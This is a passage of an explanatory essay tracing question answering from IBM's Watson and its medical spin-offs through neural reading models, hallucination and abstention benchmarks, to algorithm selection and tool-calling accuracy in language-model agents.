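According to Gianchandani, Watson's top three candidates were Toronto at 14%, Chicago at 11% and Omaha at 10%. A rule excluding cities outside the United States would have put Chicago first, but DeepQA had no such rule. It used the category only as another piece of evidence, which training had given little weight because category titles on the show are often puns or loose hints.

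IBM had tried strict rules earlier. Watson kept failing to name a month when the category was "Months of the Year", so Ferrucci told the team to allow only the 12 months as answers. Watson then missed a clue about the ninth month of the Muslim calendar, because the rule excluded Ramadan. The team found that such filters did more harm than good.

Soft evidence therefore let Watson handle loosely worded clues, but it also led to occasional answers that any person would have ruled out at once. The confidence estimate limited the damage. An answer with 14% confidence should be right about one time in seven, and Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue with confidence that low. The last clue of a game requires an answer from every player who still has money to bet, but Watson had bet only $947 and stayed well ahead.

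### The 2011 match and what IBM built for it

Watson played Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two greatest champions, over two games in February 2011. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) gives the final scores as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. Watson's practice record is more informative, because two games are a small sample and large bets can exaggerate a lead. In late 2010 Watson won 39 of 55 games (70.9%) against former contestants who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's Tournament of Champions.

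Watson could win most games without knowing more than its opponents. Tesauro and colleagues estimated how often human players try to answer, including when someone else beats them to the buzzer, and how often they are right when they do. For the ten best players in their data, the figures were 85.5% and 91.5%. Multiplying the two suggests that such players would correctly answer about 78% of all clues. For the 100 best players, the same calculation gives about 71%, which matches Watson's accuracy when it had to answer everything. The comparison is rough because the sets of clues differed and the human figures leave out clues that people would have got right by guessing. It suggests that Watson was about as good as a strong champion at finding answers, and somewhat worse than Jennings or Rutter.

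The buzzer accounted for much of Watson's advantage over human players. Players may press it only after the host has finished reading the clue, and pressing too early locks them out for a quarter of a second. A light tells human players when they can press, and they take tenths of a second to react unless they correctly guess the moment. Watson received an electronic signal and could press within about eight milliseconds. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that Watson would win about 70% of contested buzzes against two of the very best players, compared with a third if all three players were equally quick. Its opponents did best on clues where Watson was still computing or wasn't confident enough to answer.

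IBM also wrote software for choosing clues and placing bets. The team trained part of it on millions of simulated games, using statistics from about 3,000 past episodes to imitate human opponents. Watson won 50% of simulated games with simple strategies and 70% with the full set. The software made Watson a much better contestant without improving its understanding of language.

IBM and the show's producers agreed to leave out two kinds of clues that were too hard or too far from the project's purpose: those with pictures, video or sound, and those the host has to explain aloud. In one category that needed such an explanation, contestants had to split the word "Vain" into the postal abbreviations for Virginia and Indiana. Watson did have special methods for common word puzzles, such as "Rhyme Time", where a clue about the place Pelé keeps his ball has the answer "soccer locker". Puzzles are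 only 2–3% of all clues, but they usually fill whole categories, so a player who cannot do them may lose the game.

The format of *Jeopardy!* also helped Watson. In *Jeopardizing Valentine's Day*, a Language Log post from the day of the first broadcast, the computational linguist Philip Resnik argued that IBM's choice of problem was as much of an achievement as the technology. Most clues have a single fact as their answer and indicate what type of thing it is, and the game doesn't require conversation. Resnik still expected the match to be a leap forward for language technology, and singled out Watson's ability to evaluate its own answers, which most language software of the time lacked.

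### Watson's medical products

IBM soon took the Watson name into medicine. In October 2013, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system that would read patient information and medical literature and help doctors choose treatments (The Texas Tribune, 2013). The hospital spent $62.1 million on it and then abandoned it. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that auditors found the hospital had skirted its university system's purchasing rules. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the audit's finding that, as of September 2016, doctors were not using the system to treat patients and nobody had piloted it elsewhere.

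According to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, the audit did not assess whether the system worked. It is therefore weak evidence about the technology. An IBM spokesperson called the pilot a success. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, based on an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, includes a more useful account from Lynda Chin, who had led the project. Her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read medical records, which are full of abbreviations, errors and personal shorthand. A bigger obstacle was that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which groups respond to which treatment.

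STAT mainly investigated a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM had developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Doctors entered a patient's details and received a list of treatments marked as recommended, possible or not recommended. The software searched the medical literature for supporting articles, but the recommendations came entirely from training by Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors, who taught the system which treatments they preferred. It did not learn from whether patients survived. After nearly six years, the training covered seven types of cancer.

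Most studies of the product measured how often it agreed with a hospital's own doctors. The rate ranged from about 33% in an unpublished Danish study to 96% for some cancers in other countries. High agreement shows that the software can reproduce existing practice, but not that it improves treatment. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because good hospitals differ in their methods. STAT found no independent study or clinical trial that could show whether the product improved treatment, although more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use it.

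IBM also bought several health-data companies for a total of about $4 billion, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. The sale was a commercial retreat, but much of what IBM sold was databases and imaging software that came from those purchases and had little to do with DeepQA.

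### Was the architecture general?

Ferrucci and colleagues claimed in 2010 that DeepQA was not specific to *Jeopardy!* and could serve as a foundation for question answering in general. Two experiments test this claim better than Watson's commercial record does, because Watson for Oncology produced its recommendations by a different method.

The first used questions from TREC, a US government-sponsored series of tests for search and question-answering systems. TREC's questions were simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues, but they called for different sources and types of answer. In 2008 DeepQA got about 35% of them right without adaptation. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, an open-source system from Carnegie Mellon University, both scored below 50%. IBM and Carnegie Mellon then spent a few weeks adding components from those two systems to DeepQA and retrained its ranking on TREC questions. Its accuracy rose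 above 60%. When IBM repeated the experiment in 2010 with a better version of DeepQA, accuracy was 51% before adaptation and 67% after.

This supports a limited version of the claim. The framework for combining evidence carried over and made it easy to reuse other people's components, but the trained system carried over less well and needed new examples to learn which evidence was reliable. Moving to TREC was also fairly easy because its questions, like most *Jeopardy!* clues, asked for short facts.

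Medicine was a harder test. In IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, an IBM researcher who worked on Watson's medical training said it was "nothing close to a plug and play". In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) tested a medical version of Watson on 500 multiple-choice practice questions for medical students, all about patients. It got 42.0% right, compared with 30.6% for a simple search program and about 20% expected from guessing. Watson's methods therefore helped, but 42% is far too low for a system that advises doctors.

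Lally and colleagues attribute the low score to the kind of reasoning the questions need. The answer to a quiz clue is usually stated in some document, so the system has to find the right passage and extract it, but a patient's diagnosis may not be written down anywhere. One of their examples is a woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and a low level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Her diagnosis, erythropoietin deficiency, follows only from combining facts found in three different texts: low haemoglobin is linked to anaemia, the kidneys produce the hormone erythropoietin, and a lack of this hormone is a cause of her type of anaemia.

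IBM's new system, WatsonPaths, divided each case into separate findings, sent Watson short questions about them, and combined the answers in a network of causes and effects. It raised the score from 42.0% to 48.0% overall, and from 53.8% to 64.1% on the 156 questions that asked directly for a diagnosis.

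## Question answering after Watson

Watson used separate, hand-built components to analyze a clue, find candidate answers and score the evidence for each. Over the next decade researchers replaced most of them with neural networks. Early networks picked the answer out of a text they were given, and later ones handled the whole task. The clue about the man who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974 shows how the methods differ.

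### From reading a passage to answering from memory

In 2016 Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford University published SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. A system receives each question with the right paragraph, and the answer is always a run of words in that paragraph. For the Nixon clue, it might receive the question "Who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974?" and the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

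BERT, Google's 2018 language model, turns each word of the passage into a vector h that depends on both the question and the surrounding words. Training on SQuAD adds two more vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for its end. The score of the run from word *i* to word *j* is

score(*i*, *j*) = *S*·h*ᵢ* + *E*·h*ⱼ*, where *i* ≤ *j*

and the run with the highest score is the answer. Here a well-trained network should choose "Nixon" as both start and end. Watson needed a special scorer to work out that Ford granted the pardon and Nixon received it, but BERT learns such distinctions from its training data.

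In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly passed the human score on SQuAD of 82.3% exact matches with the reference answers. This comparison overstated the systems' ability. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown that adding misleading sentences to the paragraphs cut the average score of 16 systems from 75% to 36%, measured by overlap with the reference answer. A second version of SQuAD then added more than 50,000 questions that the paragraphs do not answer. A strong system that scored 86% on the original version scored 66% on the new one, largely because it had never had to decide whether a question had an answer.

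These networks also needed someone to give them the paragraph containing the answer. In 2017, Danqi Chen and colleagues used a search engine to find the text instead, and their network gave the exact answer to fewer than 30% of SQuAD questions, compared with about 70% when it received the right paragraph.

A large language model needs no passage. It receives the clue and writes the answer piece by piece:

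P("Richard Nixon" | clue) = P("Richard" | clue) × P("Nixon" | clue, "Richard")

The fact comes from the model's weights, which training adjusted on a lot of text about Nixon. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, in this way after seeing a few solved examples. But the product above is a poor substitute for Watson's confidence, because it depends on wording as well as truth. For example, "Nixon" and "Richard Nixon" are the same answer but split the probability between them. A language model can also write a plausible but false name when its training text hardly covered the subject, an error researchers call a hallucination.

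Many current systems can search the web and use the pages they find in their answers. This brings back Watson's search step, but a single model now interprets the question, writes the search query, compares the sources and writes the reply. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly perfect scores on its 1,000 short factual questions when models could use tools, while the best model without tools got 55.3% right.

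Longer answers leave more room for error. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test using conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Web search cut the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from about 60% to about 30%. On research questions, search reduced errors in the references themselves from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% but remained common at 29.5%. Much stronger models have come out since, but checking an answer still involves confirming both that the source exists and that it supports the claim.

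### Quiz questions

Ken Jennings, who now hosts *Jeopardy!*, thinks current language models would easily beat Watson. In Fox News' *'Jeopardy' host Ken Jennings 'deeply skeptical' of AI*, he adds that chatbots are very hard to stump with the show's clues.

Language models have since scored higher on Jeopardy! clues than Watson did. In *Let's Play Jeopardy! with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo answered 96.2% of 2,000 clues correctly, although the same model judged the answers, with an estimated error rate of about 1%. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (Noever and McKee, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 300 older clues and 300 recent ones, and it scored 96% and 95%. The final version of Watson scored 71.1% when it had to answer every clue, and the ten best human players would score roughly 78%, an estimate based on their buzzing and accuracy. The models answered different clues and had no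 opponents, but these differences probably don't explain such a large gap.

Because old *Jeopardy!* clues are widely available online, the models might have memorized them. Noever and McKee's best evidence against this comes from a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, which fits in a 9-gigabyte file and runs on a single graphics card. It answered 67% of all 529,939 clues in a collection covering 41 seasons, and 65% of the 8,950 clues that aired after its training data ended. If it had relied mainly on memory of the clues, the second figure should have been much lower. The Opus scores are weaker evidence because Opus 4.8 came out in 2026 and its training data may have included the recent clues, which date from 2025.

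Watson had never seen the clues in its 2011 match, and IBM also measured the 71.1% on unseen clues. Noever and McKee therefore go too far when they argue that Watson would score zero on new clues because its documents were fixed. A new clue is usually about an old fact, so both kinds of system can answer it.

Wordplay is harder for small models. Qwen2.5-14B got 88% of science clues right but only 58% of those that involved wordplay. The Russian quiz game *What? Where? When?* depends much more on wordplay. Teams have one minute to discuss each question, which often replaces the thing to guess with a capitalized pronoun. *Do Open Large Language Models Know What, Where, and When?* (Kuznetsova, Byzov et al., 2025) tested 14 open models, which anyone can download, on 2,600 of the game's questions. The best, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, got 32.4% right, while the human teams averaged 45.8%.

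One question concerned a prisoner serving a life sentence who demanded release after "HER". The answer is clinical death, a feminine noun in Russian. The prisoner had briefly died and could claim to have served the full sentence. Almost 97% of teams answered correctly, but the model answered "Constitutional Court". The model solved a question that no team got, about an achievement on a chess website that shares its name with a work from 1974. That answer, "Killer Queen", depends mainly on knowing two facts. Across all the questions, difficulty for people and difficulty for the model correlated at only about 0.19.

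Kuznetsova and colleagues warn against treating the two averages as equivalent, since one combines many teams of different strengths and the other describes a single model. They also tested only open models on these questions, and proprietary models were generally stronger in 2025. On an easier Russian quiz collection, the best proprietary model matched the reference answer exactly on 53.4% of questions, compared with 44.2% for the best open model and 64.5% for people. The 13-point gap therefore applies only to the open models of 2025, and today's best models may well have closed it. The study's best model beat a closely related one without step-by-step "thinking" by 12 points, and developers have improved that kind of reasoning a great deal since.

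### Humanity's Last Exam

As models approached perfect scores on older tests, researchers wrote harder ones. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from 2,500 questions contributed by experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Many require long reasoning as well as specialist knowledge. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set in their 2025 paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026.

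Part of the rise is due to tools, which Claude Fable 5.2 used and the models of early 2025 did not. The starting point was also low by design, because the organizers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer. Neither factor comes close to explaining a rise of 66 points in less than two years.

Some of the remaining failures may be due to errors in the exam. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts the exam's answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions. Half of these test reasoning and half test knowledge, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking* by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. In October 2026 the company measured a score of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 on this version.

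### Knowing when not to answer

The scores above count only correct answers, so a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero. A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing rather than declining to answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring helps explain why language models hallucinate, because developers improve their models on tests that reward guessing.

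To decide well whether to answer, a system needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) measured calibration on 4,326 short factual questions, both by asking models for their confidence as a percentage and by asking each question 100 times and counting how often each answer came up. More frequent answers were more likely to be right, and o1-preview's answers were right about as often as they came up. The percentages the models stated were consistently too high. So at least some models had better information about their own reliability than their stated percentages reflected.

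Artificial Analysis built a benchmark that penalizes bad guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. One asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The models may not use tools, and the instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. If *N* is the number of questions, *c* the number of correct answers and *w* the number of wrong ones, the three measures are:

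accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *w* / (*N* − *c*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *w*) / *N*

The index runs from −100 to 100. Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, as with an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it excludes the questions the model answered correctly. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions. A model with 99 correct answers and one wrong one therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%.

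In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score on the AA-Omniscience index, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate of 81% pushed its score below zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 soon afterwards, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Around April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33, and Artificial Analysis later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44.

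In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy and replaced the benchmark with a 3,000-question version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a top score of 54, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores on the two versions are not exactly comparable, but the improvement since November 2025 is very large.

### A current model in Watson's terms

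These measures can be converted into the two that IBM used for Watson, percentage answered and precision. On the original benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43.

1. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so 67 − 43 = 24% of the answers were wrong.
2. The model failed to give a correct answer to 33% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was 24/33, or about 73%.
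3. It answered 67 + 24 = 91% of the questions.
4. Its precision was 67/91, or about 74%.

The calculation treats partly correct replies as if the model had declined to answer. If all of the remaining 9% were partly correct, the model would have answered every question with a precision of 67%, so its true precision is between 67% and 74%.

The table applies the same method to other models. The figures come from Jackson and colleagues, Artificial Analysis and, for GPT-5.5, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Except for precision, the last four columns are percentages of all questions. Rounding affects some sums.

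| Model | Benchmark version | Correct | Wrong | Answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36% | 31% | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | original | 39% | 49% | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 94% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 91% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 90% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 63% | 93% |

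The two models on v1.1 were given the same questions, so their results are comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 gets more answers right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gets more than four times as many wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon is more useful if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Gemini 4 Carbon's figures are almost the same as those of Ken Jennings, who answered 62% of clues with 92% precision, but that is a coincidence. *Jeopardy!* writers choose clues that good contestants can often answer, while Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert would know and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The choice of questions greatly affects scores. Claude Opus 4.8 got about 95% on *Jeopardy!* clues, while the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 is 68%, for a newer model. Watson could also search a large store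 of documents, which models taking the benchmark are not allowed to do. A model's precision on the benchmark therefore can't show whether it is better than Watson, and ranking them would require running both on the same clues.

### Can the threshold be adjusted?

Watson's threshold was adjustable, so its results form a curve. Each model in the table has only one point, which depends partly on the instructions it was given. *SimpleQA Verified*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that with no instruction about guessing, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the benchmark's questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. When Epoch AI told models that a guess was more useful than "I don't know", the average share of questions they declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

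A model that declines many questions is not necessarily more accurate on the ones it answers. In tests by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.9% and got 55.9% of those right. Claude Opus 4 may still have chosen the questions it was most likely to get right, because its accuracy across all the questions could have been much lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Testing this would require making it answer the questions it declined.

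Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. Declining earns *t* points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. The four leading models in their study declined more often as *t* rose. But with *t* at 75% or 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

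Small models hardly respond to the threshold *t*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models on short factual questions. With *t* at 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share fell by less than one percentage point. Moon also gave the models a candidate answer and its probability of being right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Their response to the threshold averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly. Poor calibration cannot explain that failure, because the models did not have to estimate anything.

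A separate program can apply the threshold instead, as in Watson. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a component to decide which answers from the open model Qwen3-14B to accept. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of the questions, up from 20.2% with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the language model itself by reinforcement learning did not consistently improve results, and Terven and colleagues still consider reliable abstention across different sets of questions an unsolved problem.

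## Choosing the right software module for a request

Many question-answering systems do better when they can call separate software, such as a search engine or a database. Calling the right module is the third item on magfrump's list, and magfrump was sure that any operating system already did this.

An operating system chooses software modules by following rules that people wrote in advance. When someone double-clicks a PDF file, the system looks up the ending ".pdf" in a table and starts the program it finds there. When a program needs to save a file, it calls the saving subroutine by name. Neither case requires the computer to work out what anybody wants. A harder version of the milestone is to choose a module from the meaning of a request. For example, the request "make this small enough to email" names no subroutine, and the right one depends on whether "this" is a photo, a video or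 a folder. Apple's Siri, which had come out a month before magfrump's comment, could choose modules this way only for a small set of built-in tasks such as setting alarms.

### Rice's algorithm selection problem

Computer scientists had long studied a simpler version, in which all the modules do the same job and the difficulty is knowing which will do it best. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, gave this a general form, and the article that later researchers usually cite followed in 1976. The problem has four ingredients:

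- problems *x*, such as delivery routes to plan
- features *f*(*x*), which are properties a computer can measure before it solves the problem
- algorithms *A* that could solve it
- a performance measure *p*(*A*, *x*), such as speed or accuracy

The task is to find a mapping *S* from features to algorithms that performs as well as possible, for example on average:

maximize over *S*: average over *x* of *p*(*S*(*f*(*x*)), *x*)

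Suppose a company has two programs for planning delivery routes, and the only feature it can use to choose between them is whether the stops are clustered in a few towns or spread out.

| Problem | Stops | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clustered | 2 s | 40 s |
| 2 | Clustered | 4 s | 50 s |
| 3 | Spread out | 90 s | 10 s |
| 4 | Spread out | 80 s | 12 s |

Program A takes 44 seconds on average and program B takes 28, so a company that had to pick one would pick B. But A is still very useful, because using it for clustered stops and B for the rest cuts the average to 7 seconds, or 8 if measuring how clustered the stops are takes one second.

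The company could also run both programs at once and stop when either finishes. On a single processor each would run at half speed, so the average time would be 14 seconds. This is slower than using the rule, but the company wouldn't need to know which program suits which problem.

### SATzilla

Algorithm selection had its classic success on the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can be true or false and must determine whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Engineers translate many tasks into SAT, including scheduling and checking hardware designs for errors. Different solvers do well on different formulas. In one track of the 2014 SAT Competition, the best of 35 solvers solved 77% of 300 formulas, but a perfect selector choosing among the 35 for each formula would have solved 92%.

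Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe a system that chooses a solver for each formula. They prepared it in four steps:

1. They ran every candidate solver on a set of training formulas and recorded how long each took.
2. They computed features of each formula. Experts had to choose these features, which needed to be quick to compute and related to how hard a formula is.
3. For each solver, they fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of its running time. The logarithm helps because some formulas take vastly longer than others.
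4. They kept the combination of solvers that worked best on a separate set of formulas. Dropping a solver could improve the results, because the imperfect predictions sometimes selected it by mistake.

The equation in the third step is a weighted sum of the features and of products of pairs of features, which are the φ terms below:

predicted log(time) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + …

Xu and colleagues found the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a small penalty on large weights. They trained the system to predict running times rather than to name the best solver, because some mistakes waste much more time than others. In the delivery example, choosing wrongly on problem 4 wastes 68 seconds, while choosing wrongly between programs that take 10 and 12 seconds wastes only 2.

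Given a new formula, SATzilla briefly runs two solvers in case the formula is easy. If neither succeeds, it computes the formula's features, predicts how long each solver would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, SATzilla runs the next best.

SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition, where its developers chose neither the competing solvers nor the formulas. In *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, Nikolić (2011) wrote that SATzilla regularly won categories at these competitions but was hard to understand and modify. Nikolić's simpler alternative finds the training formulas most similar to the new one and uses their results to choose a solver.

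Before magfrump wrote the list, computers could therefore already choose modules well, at least when all the modules did the same job and experts had supplied the right features.

SATzilla runs at most three solvers on most formulas, but other systems run all of theirs at once. Running them all works well for SAT because it is quick to check whether a combination of values makes a formula true, so the system can stop when one solver finds such a combination. Watson could not check its answers this way, so its DeepQA software ran about 50 scorers and weighed their results. Neither method suits modules that change something in the world, because an agent that books a flight with three different airlines, for example, cannot simply keep the best booking.

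### Tool calling

Language models do not need hand-made features to match a request with a module, because both the request and a description of the module can be text. In tool calling, the model names a module and its inputs in a fixed format, and the software around the model runs the module. For the request "Will I need an umbrella in Leeds tomorrow?", the model might name a weather forecast module and give the place and date as inputs. Many systems now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains how MCP works.

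1. The harness asks each connected program which tools it offers. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of its inputs:

```
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "description": "Returns the weather forecast for a city on a given date",
 "inputs": {"city": "text", "date": "text"}}
```

2. The harness adds these descriptions to the model's context, which is all the text the model has in front of it, along with the user's request.
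3. The model writes a structured call:

```
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {"city": "Leeds", "date": "2026-12-06"}}
```

4. The harness runs the forecast program and returns the result to the model, and the usual agent loop continues.

A common standard such as MCP saves a lot of work. Linking 10 kinds of agent to 100 tools would otherwise take up to 1,000 separate connections, but with MCP each agent and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

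In Rice's terms, the text of the request replaces the features, and the language model is the mapping from requests to modules. Unlike SATzilla, the model usually has no data on each module's past performance, so it depends on accurate descriptions of the modules.

Tool calling is easy to confuse with a mixture of experts, a design for the inside of a neural network. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router scores several subnetworks, called experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). It sends the token's vector *x* to the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

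output = Σ *gᵢ*(*x*) *Eᵢ*(*x*)

Here *Eᵢ* is the output of expert *i* and *gᵢ* is the weight the router gives it. Mistral AI's Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight experts in each such layer and uses two per token. Training shapes the experts and the router together without assigning each expert a defined job, and Mixtral's developers found no obvious pattern of experts specializing by subject. The design mainly saves computation, and a model can have it without being able to call any outside software.

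### Accuracy with more tools

*HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on 500 requests each. Each request came with one correct tool and a varying number of randomly chosen others.

| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

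Even small models from 2024 and early 2025 could therefore choose a tool from a short list by meaning. Accuracy fell by about ten percentage points as the list grew from 10 to 100 tools, but the decline was not steady. Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored 87.4% with 500 tools, then fell to 65% with 2,000. Language models wrote the requests, probably more clearly than people would, so real users might get worse results. The alternatives were also chosen at random, which makes them easier to rule out than tools that do nearly the same thing.

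Li and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba Cloud, found a similar decline in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, whose accuracy on the public benchmark ToolBench fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640. In a separate test with cloud-computing tools, models shown more tools also became more likely to call none.

Long lists of tools are also slow and expensive to process, and eventually they do not fit in a model's context. Alibaba's tool descriptions are so long that 125 of them filled Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context. Gemini 3 Flash's million-token context could hold 774, but one of Alibaba's security services alone has more than 921 tools.

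The usual solution is to search the catalogue first and show the model only a shortlist. Li and colleagues combined two searches. One compares vectors that represent the meaning of the request and of each description, so it can match "machine" with "server". The other, BM25, matches words much as one of Watson's scorers did, which helps with product names and technical terms. The system then combines the two rankings:

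score = 1 / (*c* + rank in first search) + 1 / (*c* + rank in second search)

With *c* = 60, a common choice, a tool ranked fifth in both searches scores 0.0308, while one ranked first in one search and twentieth in the other scores 0.0289. The method therefore favours tools that the searches agree on.

With this hybrid search, Qwen3.6-Plus chose correctly 81.6% of the time from a catalogue of 3,616 Alibaba tools. The 78.2% figure comes from a different set of tools, so the two results do not show that accuracy rose as the catalogue grew. Vector search alone, which led to 72.1% on the same 3,616 tools, is a fairer comparison. The whole catalogue could not fit in the model's context, since even 752 of these tools were too many.

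A shortlist can fail in two ways, because the search may miss the right tool or the model may pick the wrong one from the list:

P(correct choice) = P(right tool is on the list) × P(model picks it, given that it is there)

The table applies this to both studies. Dividing the overall accuracy by the search's success rate gives the middle column.

| Study and search method | Right tool on the list | Picked when on the list | Correct overall |
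|---|---|---|---|
| Laddha and colleagues, word matching (BM25), 10 of 2,000 tools | 61.1% | 97% | 59% |
| Laddha and colleagues, vectors, 10 of 2,000 tools | 87.6% | 87% | 76% |
| Li and colleagues, vectors, 15 of 3,616 tools | 83.1% | 87% | 72.1% |
| Li and colleagues, hybrid, 15 of 3,616 tools | 98.2% | 83% | 81.6% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 65% when Laddha and colleagues showed it all 2,000 tools. A shortlist from word matching lowered that score, while one from vector search raised it. The figure in the middle column is lower for better searches, probably because a weak search finds the right tool mainly for easy requests.

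With the hybrid search, nearly all the remaining errors come from the model's choice among the 15 tools. Some of these may not be real errors, because tool benchmarks often accept only one answer even though another tool might do the job equally well.

A search model trained on one set of tools may not work as well on another. Li and colleagues tested a model that others had trained on ToolBench. It was nearly perfect on that benchmark, but on Alibaba's 3,616 tools it included the right tool in its results only 78.6% of the time.

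### Correcting for chance

A long shortlist often includes the right tool by luck. If one tool out of 100 is right, a random list of 95 tools contains it 95% of the time. A search that returns 95 tools and includes the right one 95% of the time therefore does no better than chance.

Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure that corrects for this, which they call bits-over-random:

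BoR = log₂(*P*observed / *P*random)

*P*observed is how often the list contains at least one suitable tool. *P*random is how often a random list of the same length would. With *N* tools in the catalogue, *R* suitable ones and *K* on the list,

*P*random = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Zero bits means no better than chance, and each additional bit means twice as good.

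One example has 58 tools, four of which are suitable. A random list of five contains at least one suitable tool 31% of the time, so a perfect search scores 1.7 bits. A random list of 20 contains one 83% of the time, so a perfect search scores only 0.28 bits. A list of all 58 tools always contains one, so it scores zero.

Repantis and colleagues suggest that this explains why agents struggle to choose tools, but the measure does not show this. A score of zero means nothing has narrowed the list of tools. The model may still choose well from the full list, as the small models did in about 88% of cases with 100 tools.

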